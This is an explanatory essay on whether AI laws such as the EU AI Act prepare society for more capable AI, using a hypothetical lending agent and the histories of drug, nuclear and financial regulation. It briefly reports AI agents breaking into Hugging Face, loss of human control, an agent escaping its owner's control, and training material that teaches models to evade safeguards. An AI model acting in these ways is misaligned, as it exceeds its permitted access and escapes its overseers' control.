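# Do current AI governance rules prepare society for more capable AI systems?

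## Which rules are meant, and what would it mean for them to prepare society?

AI governance is the set of laws, technical standards and public bodies through which governments steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of it is recent. The European Union's AI Act, the world's first comprehensive AI law, entered into force in August 2024. The United States has no federal equivalent, but *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the previous year's number, and enacted almost 150.

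These laws mostly respond to harms that have already happened, such as those from biased hiring software or faked intimate images. Many of their supporters also argue that governing today's AI well is the best preparation for more capable AI, because it builds the regulators, laws and habits that society will need later. A more capable system may do more kinds of work, act for longer without supervision, or outperform the people who check it, and a rule that works for one of these changes may fail for another.

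### A credit score and an agent

Suppose a program scores credit applicants by reading their income and payment history and returning a number, which a loan officer looks at before deciding. The EU's AI Act classes this program as a "high-risk AI system" because Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses of AI, includes judging whether a person is creditworthy. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) reads that entry broadly. Under this reading, the score may be a number, a ranking or a label, and a credit agency's system counts even if a different company uses the score to decide. Adding a human reviewer does not take the system off the list. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the provider (the organisation that develops the system) and the deployer (the one that uses it) then have duties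 on risk management, transparency, human oversight and data governance.

Those duties suit the program because it has one purpose, known inputs, and an output that somebody can inspect before it affects the applicant.

Now suppose the lender gives the job to an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal through many steps, using software tools, with little human input. The lender tells it to clear a backlog of loan applications, and it works for several days. It reads bank statements, looks up employers, writes a small scoring program that it later deletes, passs some files to other agents, emails applicants for missing documents, and approves or refuses loans. The agent has scored several thousand people, although the lender never bought a credit-scoring program.

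The example is invented, but the technology for it exists. In late 2026 the strongest models work as agents, alone or in teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

The AI Act probably still applies to the lender's agent. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat several linked systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, and the draft expressly mentions agents. A developer cannot easily avoid this by selling the agent as an all-purpose assistant. Under the general part of the guidelines, a system sold for general use counts as intended for high-risk uses too, unless the provider limits its use clearly and consistently in all its materials, not just in the terms of service. If a general-purpose system is outside the high-risk class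 and a lender starts using it for loan decisions, the lender can itself acquire the provider's duties. These guidelines are still a draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

The European Commission holds that AI agents are not a separate legal category and that the AI Act's existing definitions are enough to cover them, but its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes officials' thinking as "only preliminary".

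*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a legal and technical analysis, concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if their behaviour changes over time in ways nobody can trace. It advises providers to begin with a complete inventory of what the agent does in the outside world, where its data goes, which other systems it connects to and whom it affects. The inventory for the lender's agent would grow with every file, unlike the single page needed for the old scoring program.

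### Five groups of requirements

The rules at issue fall into five groups, most of which are older than the current generation of AI. Three of the groups (privacy, explanation and recourse to a human) are among the principles in the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House published in 2022 and California's legislature endorsed the following year.

- Accountability rules make an organisation answer for its system to a body that can impose consequences. New York City's 2021 law on automated hiring tools, for example, requires an independent audit every year.
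- Explanation rules entitle people to learn how a system contributed to a decision about them. Article 86 of the AI Act gives this right to people whom a deployer's decision significantly affects, where the decision rests on the output of most kinds of Annex III system.
- Privacy rules limit what organisations may do with personal data. California's Assembly Bill 1008 of 2024 confirmed that the state's privacy act covers personal information in the output of AI systems.
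- Rules on human intervention let a person bring a human being into an automated decision, one that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts such decisions when their effects are serious.
- Limits on exploitation restrain the costs that AI companies and their customers can shift onto workers and the environment. The AI Act classes many systems that manage workers as high-risk, including, in the Commission's example, one that lowers a ride-hailing driver's pay when passengers' ratings fall.

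AI law gives the least attention to the environmental harms in the last group. Curl and Rozenshtein leave them out of their map because they study harms from using AI, not from making it. That is a reasonable limit for a primer, but it leaves the electricity and water that AI consumes to energy and planning law, and the officials who apply it may never think of themselves as governing AI.

### Two families of AI law

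Lawmakers use "AI" for two technologies with little in common. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee contrasted them well in *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), written for a hearing that May.

Automated decision systems are fairly simple tools that learn from past records to predict one thing about a person and return a score, a classification or a recommendation. Their failures are well documented. Amazon gave up on automating its hiring after finding that its system screened out women, because it had learned from ten years of résumés that came mostly from men. In a 2021 study, a sepsis prediction tool that hundreds of American hospitals had adopted missed two thirds of cases. The legal remedies focus on the person affected. A California bill of 2025, AB 1018, would have given that person notice, a chance to correct the data, a way to opt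 out and a right to appeal, with outside auditors checking the system. Colorado's 2024 act requires developers to take reasonable care against discrimination, though when Curl and Rozenshtein wrote in March 2026, the state had delayed it until at least June.

Frontier models are the most advanced general-purpose AI models, which companies build into many products. The Committee worried about deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks or the making of biological weapons, about malfunctions that include loss of human control, and about effects on whole markets. It called these risks "speculative and remote" at the time, but potentially catastrophic. That description and its account of what the models can do soon became outdated, but legislators still face the problem it identified. They may regulate the wrong thing if they act early, or be too late if they wait for proof. Law on frontier models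 therefore regulates the developer, based on what the model can do, before it has harmed anyone in particular.

Most of the five groups of requirements began as rules for automated decisions, and they depend on there being an affected person and an identifiable decision. The claim that they prepare society for more capable AI mainly concerns frontier models and the agents that run on them, so it needs an argument that rules for automated decisions will also be useful for those systems. Agents make this question pressing because they belong to both categories. The lender's agent, for example, runs on a general-purpose model and does a job on the list of sensitive uses.

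### The EU AI Act and its dates

The AI Act contains both families of rules in one text of 113 articles. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing updated in October 2026, says that the Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The Commission's original 2021 proposal sorted systems by risk. Parliament and the member states added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations, so a law about uses needed a second part about models before anyone could apply it.

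The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and harmful manipulation, according to *AI Act*, the European Commission's public overview of the law. It allows high-risk systems under certain conditions, requires transparency about certain others, such as chatbots, and sets no rules for the rest.

A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. The first is that it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. The second is that its intended purpose appears in Annex III, an exhaustive list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A provider may exempt a listed system by its own assessment if the system does only narrow or preparatory work and does not profile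 people.

Every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties, and providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from such models. A model's autonomy and use of tools can help determine whether it belongs in that class. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these providers. National authorities still supervise a lender that only uses someone else's agent, so two levels of government would oversee the lender's agent.

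The Act takes effect in stages, and in 2026 the EU postponed the most important ones. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the high-risk rules by sixteen months for Annex III uses and by a year for AI in regulated products. The legislators cited delays in preparing technical standards and the national bodies that would apply the rules. Parliament's briefing dates the adoption to 29 May 2026, but the Official Journal, the authentic source of EU law, records Parliament's vote on 16 June, the Council's decision on 29 June and signature on 8 July. The regulation entered into force on 27 July. With these changes, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* is as follows.

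| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties and of the bans; transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses (originally 2 August 2026) |
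| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

In December 2026, the AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to any credit-scoring system. Some systems will remain exempt after December 2027, because a system already on the market by then must comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change, but other old scoring systems could stay exempt indefinitely if left unchanged. The exemption will be harder to keep for agents, because developers revise them often.

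### Four tests

A rule can exist when stronger AI systems arrive and still fail to prepare society for them. It can succeed or fail in four respects: whether it still covers those systems, whether people can still carry it out, whether it builds capacity that is usable for other purposes, and whether anybody enforces it.

Which AI systems a rule covers depends on what triggers it. The AI Act's high-risk rules apply based on a system's purpose, regardless of its ability. The list of high-risk uses includes pricing life insurance but not car insurance. An agent that does only unlisted work stays outside these rules, however capable it is and however long it runs on its own. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses, subject to legal conditions and a three-month period in which Parliament or the Council may object. Officials can therefore close gaps if they notice them in time.

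A rule may apply to a system and still require something that people can no longer do. In the Commission's ride-hailing example, human oversight of drivers' pay "exists formally", but in practice the algorithm alone determines the pay, and appeals rarely change the result. That system is simple by 2026 standards, and a reviewer who cannot usefully check a pay formula will not do better at checking several days of an agent's work.

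Capacity means the staff, expertise, legal powers, information and money that let a public body make and enforce rules. Only some of it transfers from one technology to another. New York's audit law created a small industry of auditing firms, though in 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee found that the industry still had no uniform standards. An auditor who compares how a hiring tool treats men and women learns how to get records from a reluctant company, which would help in investigating an AI agent's developer, but learns very little about whether the agent will misuse a password.

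Enforcement is the clearest test of whether rules prepare society, and many rules have not yet been enforced. Providers of general-purpose models had duties under the AI Act for a year before the AI Office could enforce them. Until an authority has the power to demand information or impose fines, and sometimes uses it, companies may claim to comply without changing what they do, and officials get no practice in enforcement.

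The same rule can do well on one question and poorly on another. A text from 2024 is unlikely to fit the systems of 2030 unchanged, but a rule with poor reach can still help prepare society if investigators have gained training under it and powers they can use elsewhere. A rule that formally covers every new system but produces only completed forms would do very little to prepare society.

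## Why might rules for today's AI help or hinder the governance of stronger AI?

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American organisation that works on large-scale risks from AI, published a one-sentence statement, signed by leading AI scientists and company heads, that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that other risks from AI were as important and much more urgent. They asked why anyone would trust society to deal with future AI if it will not do the hard work of dealing with the AI it has. They recommended institutions that reduce existing risks and also prepare society for new ones. They also distrusted the industry leaders who signed, because these leaders were best placed to profit from AI and rules about future rogue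 systems might entrench them.

Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) argue in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that once a first AI law exists, lawmakers can meet a new threat by amending it instead of writing another from scratch. A single requirement can also address both current harms and the risks of stronger AI. In red teaming, for example, testers attack a model to find its faults. They may be looking for toxic output, but their tests also show how the model behaves in unfamiliar situations, how easily people can manipulate it and how much dangerous information it contains. The three law professors think fear of catastrophe helps efforts against current harms too, because it brings money and political attention to laws that also cover discrimination and privacy.

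The Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the statement on extinction risk from AI, has argued that some rules for present harms could also reduce future ones. Its one-page *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, written when the AI Act was still a proposal, endorses three measures that others had devised for present harms: legal liability, closer scrutiny of how companies develop models, and human oversight of automated systems. Liability would compensate victims of bias and misinformation and give developers a reason to put safety first. Rules on training data could reduce bias and might also prevent some harms from badly specified goals. A person who can override an unfair decision might also notice a hazardous system and switch it off, but only if they can understand what the system is doing, which more capable AI could make harder.

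Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, reach a similar recommendation from the opposite side of the debate. Their organisation, AlgorithmWatch, objects to making human-level or superhuman AI the main subject of policy. It wants accountability now, so that today's decisions leave institutions able to face "whatever future arrives". They also describe how present harms could lead to catastrophe if human rights violations erode democracy, coordination then fails, and society can no longer deal with an existential threat. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argues that harms from existing systems can worsen other existential risks, even if nobody builds a superintelligence with the wrong goals. This is a separate reason to govern today's AI, since less discrimination and disinformation would leave society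 more resilient even if regulators learned nothing from doing so. Neither work measures the size of the effect.

### From a rule to a better-prepared society

The institution-building argument bundles together several causal steps, any of which can fail while the others hold.

An agency that enforces a hiring law needs staff who can read a technical file and question an engineer. These staff will still be useful when AI is more capable if the agency can keep them when AI companies offer more money, and if they have learned to investigate software as well as one industry's paperwork. Watney, who leads public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* that capable institutions need the same building blocks in almost every policy area. He proposes a reserve of technical experts who could move from AI companies into public service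 and back. He also gives an example of a government failing to build this capacity. For about $84 million a year, the American government could have a Center for AI Standards and Innovation able to carry out the president's own AI plan, but it has not done so, largely because of inertia and because the issue gets little political attention.

Legal powers remain in place when officials leave. A power to demand documents or stop a product will cover stronger AI if the law applies it to developers in general, not only to sellers of hiring tools. Tokson and colleagues would amend laws that are too narrow, but the legislature must be willing to reopen the law and a majority must want to strengthen it. When the EU reopened the AI Act in 2026, it added a ban but also postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

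A duty to report incidents helps with stronger AI only if it covers the kinds of incidents that stronger AI causes. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research institute LawAI, examines the case in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. LawAI found key limitations in the Act's reporting duty and warns that similar incidents could go unreported unless authorities interpret the rules for general-purpose models in light of those rules' purpose. Good reporting could also help outside Europe, because the Act allows EU regulators to share such information with their American counterparts.

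Court judgments outlast the products that caused the dispute, but their usefulness for governing later AI depends on what the court decided. A ruling that a developer owes a duty of care to people its model injures would also apply to later models, while a ruling on whether a credit score counts as an "automated decision" might apply to very few of them. Cases that settle create no precedent. The AI Now Institute, quoted by the Center for AI Safety, warned that a standard legal disclaimer could let developers pass all responsibility to their customers, in which case a judge might never consider the developer's own conduct.

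Mandatory audits give auditors paying clients, and Watney wants a healthy group of outside auditing organisations that can work faster than government. These auditors would help with stronger AI if they could examine models directly and a bad result had consequences for the client. Otherwise, companies will choose whichever auditor sells the cheapest certificate.

Habits inside companies may last after people have forgotten the rule that started them. Engineers who have always kept logs and tested before release will probably continue. But the habits have to form in the right companies. Credit law may make a bank careful without changing anything at the laboratory whose model the bank rents. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) also lists as open questions whether codes of ethics change programmers' decisions and whether public criticism of a faulty product makes the company fix it.

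Finally, laws need supporters. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* recommends starting with organisations and relationships, which can be built before it is clear what they will be needed for. Today's harms may be the best way to recruit supporters. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern about AI rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. A campaign that recruits people over chatbots and mental health would still have to keep their support for a bill on loss of control over frontier models. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, argues that even people who already accept the catastrophic danger are unreliable allies, because they call for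 targeted legislation and then oppose the targeted bill that is actually proposed.

### Can people who fear different harms work together?

Any such coalition would have to include two groups with a history of mutual distrust. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called them "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed that they reconcile around their shared interest in AI. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued that the division was a mistake, because policies and collaborations on today's issues could significantly affect long-term outcomes, and people working on today's issues could use the long-term group's forecasts.

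In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four questions: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. All four are matters of degree, and the answers can combine in many ways. For example, simple algorithms might entrench inequality for generations, which is a long-term effect of present-day technology. A law against that could be excellent long-term policy and still do nothing to control more capable systems.

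Stix and Maas proposed that the two groups work together without settling their differences, through what constitutional law calls an "incompletely theorized agreement". People who disagree about principles agree on a practical measure because the need is urgent and their argument is unlikely to end soon. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was reached this way. For AI, they suggested agreements on military uses, disinformation, protection from manipulation, and care in publishing research that others could misuse. They warned that such an agreement may collapse suddenly, since nobody has worked out its limits, and that it may cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. It may also shrink to a vague principle such as "responsible AI", so they advised tying it to a concrete measure.

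*Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) makes a more ambitious proposal, that both groups place every risk on one chart by likelihood and impact, as companies do, and respond to each in proportion. A chemical manufacturer, for example, plans for spills next month and for the eventual end of its carbon-heavy business, and sees no conflict between the two. In the paper's hypothetical example, extinction is unlikely but has the greatest impact, while discrimination is extremely likely but does less damage overall.

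Loi and colleagues explain why some critics would object to ranking present harms and extinction risk together. If a person multiplies even a one per cent chance of extinction by all future generations, it outweighs any present harm, so the result of the ranking is decided in advance. The objection is fair, but it has much less force against an agreement on a single rule, since two people can both vote for mandatory incident reports while ranking the dangers in opposite orders.

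The vocabulary of this debate is also out of date. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) proposed no longer calling risks "long-term" when many experts expected them within the decade. A single agent like the lender's could both discriminate against an applicant and escape its owner's control.

### Does one danger take attention from another?

Critics of the extinction statement feared that talk of future catastrophe would distract people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Participants read five news items about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none. The items were real headlines that ChatGPT had rewritten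 in a single newspaper style so that only their content would differ.

The catastrophic headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Belief that it could cause immediate harms did not fall, and in the first experiment it rose slightly. The second experiment gave the critics some support, because readers of the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not appear in the larger third experiment. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

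The experiments are good evidence about newspaper readers, but they do not show how a ministry divides its budget, so *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. The experiments also tested only whether fear of catastrophe displaces worry about bias. The risk to the institution-building argument is the opposite, that enforcing rules on bias will displace preparation for catastrophe.

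According to Häggström, AI ethics and AI safety may compete for a fixed amount of attention to AI's effects on society, or interest in one may increase attention to both. Häggström, who leans towards the safety side, reviews two preliminary studies from 2023, and both favour the second possibility. In one, attention and resources for AI ethics rose after that spring's surge of publicity about existential risk, though much else changed in the same months. The other was an experiment in which exposure to safety concerns increased support for dealing with ethical problems.

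Staff are a harder case than attention because an inspector reviewing credit scores cannot work on frontier models at the same time. The best reply is that an agency with nothing to enforce would probably not have hired the inspector at all. The EU also divides the work between national authorities and the AI Office, so time spent on credit scores does not directly reduce the time for frontier models. But both recruit from the same small group of experts, and a government that fills its posts with specialists in one kind of compliance may have no room for the people it needs to oversee stronger AI.

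### How early rules could do harm

Legislators can pass many AI laws without addressing the most capable systems. Curl and Rozenshtein complain that the media call everything "AI legislation", whether the subject is deepfakes, biased decisions or rogue AI, so the number of new laws is a poor measure of preparation for any one of them. Sætra and Danaher found a related fault in the draft AI Act, which judged how serious a risk was by the area in which a system was used. They thought this sensible for critical infrastructure but insufficient for AI risk as a whole. The best defence of ill-fitting rules comes from Stix and Maas, who argue that such rules often provide the second-best tool when a new problem arrives faster than lawmakers can draft. This is persuasive for a general power to demand records, which officials can use immediately, but much less so for a list of sensitive uses that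 omits the new problem.

A second danger is that rules create the appearance of control. Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, goes further and proposes that, as regulation and AI both become more complex, additional rules can reduce an organisation's actual control over its systems. Frimpong distinguishes "formalisation", meaning visible structures such as committees and policies, from control, the ability to change or stop what a system does. Four mechanisms would push them apart:

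- Authority scatters. In a bank that lends with AI, the technology team runs the system, compliance interprets the rules, lawyers handle liability, another team looks after the data, and operational managers apply the results.
- Organisations set up ethics committees that can advise but cannot veto.
- They come to depend on outside vendors for their AI and for the tools of compliance, while remaining answerable for the outcome.
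- Reviews and approvals slow everyone down when a fault needs a quick response.

The hypothesis is theoretical: Frimpong presents no new data, states that the paper does not test cause and effect, and offers six propositions for others to examine. An earlier study by Frimpong and Botchey found that many AI governance roles in organisations were advisory and short of resources, but this does not show that regulation made them so. Banks also have commercial reasons to rent AI from outside vendors, and would do so without an AI law. Frimpong expects the effect mainly in large, heavily regulated organisations with opaque systems and weak internal authority.

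Frimpong does not oppose regulation, and the paper's remedies address its warning well. Regulators could check whether someone has clear authority to halt a deployment, has technical access to the system and can audit the vendor. Such rules would be harder to satisfy with paperwork, and they would become more useful as systems acted faster and for longer.

Early rules may also write a mistaken idea into law. Watney notes that two or three years ago, safety researchers generally favoured including their own work in models' training data, so that the models would understand what people wanted. The emerging view is now the opposite, because the same material can teach a model to evade the safeguards it describes. A statute that required the older practice would now be doing damage. Watney concludes that governments should build institutions able to revise their decisions, and should prefer measures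 that keep options open. Stix and Maas point out that waiting has a drawback too, because other interests will settle how the public and politicians think about AI, perhaps as an arms race. Their argument supports acting early on powers and information, but not writing this year's technical methods into a statute.

Watney warns that if one party becomes too closely identified with AI safety, the other may define itself by opposing it, and the next administration may gut the institutions the last one built. The usual answer is to seek support from both parties, so that a new administration revises those institutions instead. Such support is hard to get, but the range of issues helps, because a legislator with no interest in rogue AI may care a great deal about children's safety or cyberattacks.

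In the forum post *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, MichaelDickens (2026) calls for an international ban on superintelligence until somebody can prove it safe, and asks what lighter rules, such as published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection, are worth in the meantime. These rules would do little directly against AI with the wrong goals, but they could reveal who is able to build advanced systems, make alarming behaviour public before it becomes catastrophic, and accustom politicians to regulating AI. But campaigners have limited time, companies may write ineffective frameworks, and legislators may ask why they need new rules when they already have some. Dickens judges weak rules modestly good and strong ones much better, and notes that supporting a weak bill has almost no downside when no stronger bill is competing with it.

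The post is one person's reasoning, and Dickens acknowledges that there is little evidence on the decisive point, whether small rules lead to large ones. Dickens found cases where strong regulation followed weak regulation and others where nothing followed. Even in the successful cases, a change in public attitudes might have produced both. The most rigorous research Dickens could find was a 1983 review of psychological experiments on whether people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one, and its results were mixed. The climate essay argues more confidently that small victories do not relieve the pressure for larger ones, but it relies on a general reading of successful movements. Dickens was also asking about the step from light to strict rules on frontier developers, which is smaller than the step from a law on hiring software to those strict rules.

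## Have regulators of other technologies grown with what they regulate?

American drug regulation is the best-known case of modest early rules growing into strong ones. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began by policing labels and purity, and it can now keep a new medicine off the market until the maker proves it is safe and effective. The change took 56 years and two drug disasters, so it matters how much of it was due to the agency and how much to the disasters.

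### From labels to clinical trials

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned adulterated drugs and set some labelling rules. Makers did not have to test a drug before selling it, and they rarely had to list its ingredients. Officials also struggled to prosecute false claims of cures, as FDA historian John Swann explains in the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. In the 1930s the agency campaigned for a new law with an exhibition of harmful or worthless products that the old one allowed. *Part II*, the FDA's history of the reform, lists a useless diabetes remedy, an eyelash dye that blinded at least one woman, and a radium tonic that killed its users slowly. Even so, the bill languished in Congress for five years.

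In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved sulfanilamide, an effective drug against streptococcal infections, in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. It checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, and shipped it across the country as "Elixir Sulfanilamide". More than 100 people died. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the bottles, and with local officials they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). Selling a poisonous drug without testing whether it was safe was legal. The FDA could seize the stock only because the label said "elixir", which falsely implied that the mixture contained alcohol, instead of "solution".

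Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the following June. Companies now had to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it, and the FDA gained express authority to inspect factories.

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, a 2007 study of the act, calls it a "commonplace assertion" among scholars that new regulation follows tragedies. But earlier tragedies had not been enough. Other drugs had already killed or blinded people, as the FDA's commissioner pointed out in 1937, and Congress had not replaced the law. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter gives more credit to the agency and its allies, according to a former FDA employee's review of his book in Asterisk. In this account, the elixir received little news coverage until a government report highlighted the death of a young girl, and the recall persuaded Congress that the FDA could handle more power. The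 agency had campaigned for the law, provided evidence and shown its competence, and the deaths secured the votes. Congress also responded to the deaths by adding the section on new drugs, which became the act's most important clause.

The next test came from a danger nobody had in mind in 1938. In September 1960 the FDA received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in many countries, and assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer. Under the 1938 act, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened. Kelsey found testimonials instead of clinical evidence and returned the application as incomplete. The company complained to her superiors, who supported her. When a British medical journal linked the drug to nerve damage, she asked for proof that it was safe in pregnancy, partly because her wartime research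 had shown that drugs can reach the fetus. Late in 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia connected thalidomide with severe birth defects. There were 8,000 to 10,000 cases worldwide, including about 17 in the United States.

This is the most persuasive example for the institution-building argument. A rule written because of antifreeze brought a very different danger before an official who was trained to question it and had the power to refuse approval.

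The 1962 law that followed had little to do with thalidomide. It grew out of hearings on drug prices that Senator Estes Kefauver opened in 1959, during which a former company executive said that some products did not work. The industry, the American Medical Association and, at first, the White House opposed Kefauver's bill. In July 1962, with the bill struggling, his staff leaked the story of Kelsey's refusal to the *Washington Post*, and by October the bill was law. It required proof that drugs were effective and replaced the 60-day rule with a requirement for explicit FDA approval.

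The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, quotes two drug researchers who doubt that the 1962 rules would have kept thalidomide off the American market. They argue that the usual laboratory animals would not have revealed the harm, and that the birth defects might have been too rare to appear in a drug application of ordinary size. This is a good objection to the popular story, but it overlooks the 1962 law's rules on trials, which gave the FDA closer control and required patients' informed consent. About ten of the American cases came from what the company called an investigation, in which more than 1,000 doctors gave the drug to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients.

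Much of the later growth needed no new statute. FDA officials interpreted the requirement for evidence of effectiveness to mean randomised controlled trials, and defined the phases of testing that companies still follow. The *Asterisk* reviewer thinks the agency has improved greatly since the 1970s, but agrees, with qualifications, that it has delayed treatments and made drug development needlessly expensive. The agency's capacity can also shrink, and the review reports that it has recently lost an estimated 15% of its employees.

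*Certified Safe* (2024) compares frontier AI with drug development in the 1930s, when companies largely regulated themselves, and argues for approval before release. The comparison is weakest on testing. A few simple animal experiments in 1937 would have shown that Elixir Sulfanilamide was poisonous, but nobody has an equally dependable test of whether an AI system will act against its owner's wishes.

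### A regulator with a second job

Unlike the FDA, which never had to make the drug industry grow, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave it both duties while it also ran the weapons programme.

*A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes an early case in which the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) put promoting nuclear power ahead of regulating it. In 1956 a group of electricity companies applied to build an advanced type of reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety advisers reported that they had too little information to be sure it could run there without danger to the public. The AEC's chairman had already accepted an invitation to the ground-breaking ceremony. The commissioners approved construction three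 to one, on condition that the group resolve the safety doubts before starting the reactor, and refused to give Michigan's governor the advisers' report.

Congressional staff then considered splitting the agency but advised against it, mainly because a body that only regulated would have trouble recruiting qualified people. Congress settled for smaller reforms, including public hearings on reactor applications and publication of the advisers' reports. The shortage of experts helped preserve the conflict of interest for almost two more decades, a discouraging precedent for governments that now struggle to hire AI specialists.

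Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's caseload of licences and inspections rose by about 600 per cent, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent. Companies were also ordering plants of up to about 1,000 megawatts when operating experience was limited to about 200. The AEC had relied on the containment building, the heavy shell around a reactor, to hold in the radioactivity even if the core melted. In 1967 an expert group acknowledged that a melted core could break through the shell if the emergency cooling failed. Safety therefore depended on cooling systems that hardly anyone had tested.

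The AEC nevertheless moved money from this research to its favoured new reactor design. In small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971, about 90 per cent of the emergency coolant flowed out of the break in the system. The agency tried to keep the results from the public and even from its oversight committee in Congress. The results cast doubt on the calculations the AEC had used to predict what would happen in an accident, though they did not prove that the cooling would fail, because the tests differed a good deal from a real reactor.

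This case most resembles the problem of more capable AI among those here, because a safeguard that worked at one scale became doubtful at another. The regulator had the institutional capacity for its own experts to notice this, but its leaders had other priorities.

Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) without waiting for an accident. Environmental groups had beaten the AEC in court in 1971, and hearings on emergency cooling had exposed disagreements among its own scientists. By 1974, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should do the promoting and the regulating, according to *Our History* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The law dates from October 1974 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025), and the NRC opened as the new regulator the following January. The NRC was independent, but it gave much greater weight to small equipment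 failures and operator training only after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where such failures preceded the melting of about half a reactor's core.

### Supervisors who had power and did not use it

Before 2008, American financial supervision had old agencies, experienced staff and broad legal powers, which are most of what advocates of institution-building call for. In 1994 Congress gave the Federal Reserve, the central bank, the power to ban unfair mortgage lending. The Federal Reserve did not use that power to issue broad rules until July 2008, after the market for risky mortgages had collapsed.

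Another agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, did foresee trouble. In 1998 its chair, Brooksley Born, asked whether new rules were needed for privately traded derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a loan or a share price. The heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission objected, and in 2000 Congress exempted most of these contracts from regulation by both commissions. The insurance group AIG later sold vast amounts of one kind of derivative as protection against losses on mortgage securities.

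AIG owned a savings bank, so its group supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision, an agency designed for savings banks. Fees from the firms it supervised funded the office, and a firm could often change regulators by changing its charter. Countrywide, one of the largest mortgage lenders, switched to the office's supervision in 2007. The government had to rescue AIG in September 2008, and Congress voted in 2010 to abolish the office.

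In 2011, the majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up, concluded that regulators had ample power in many areas and chose not to use it. The dissenting members put more weight on other causes. Alan Greenspan, who led the Federal Reserve for most of the period leading up to the crisis, told Congress in 2008 that it had been a mistake to trust banks' self-interest to protect their shareholders. Officials who work with an industry for a long time can adopt its assumptions as they learn its methods.

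### How the AI Act acquired rules for models

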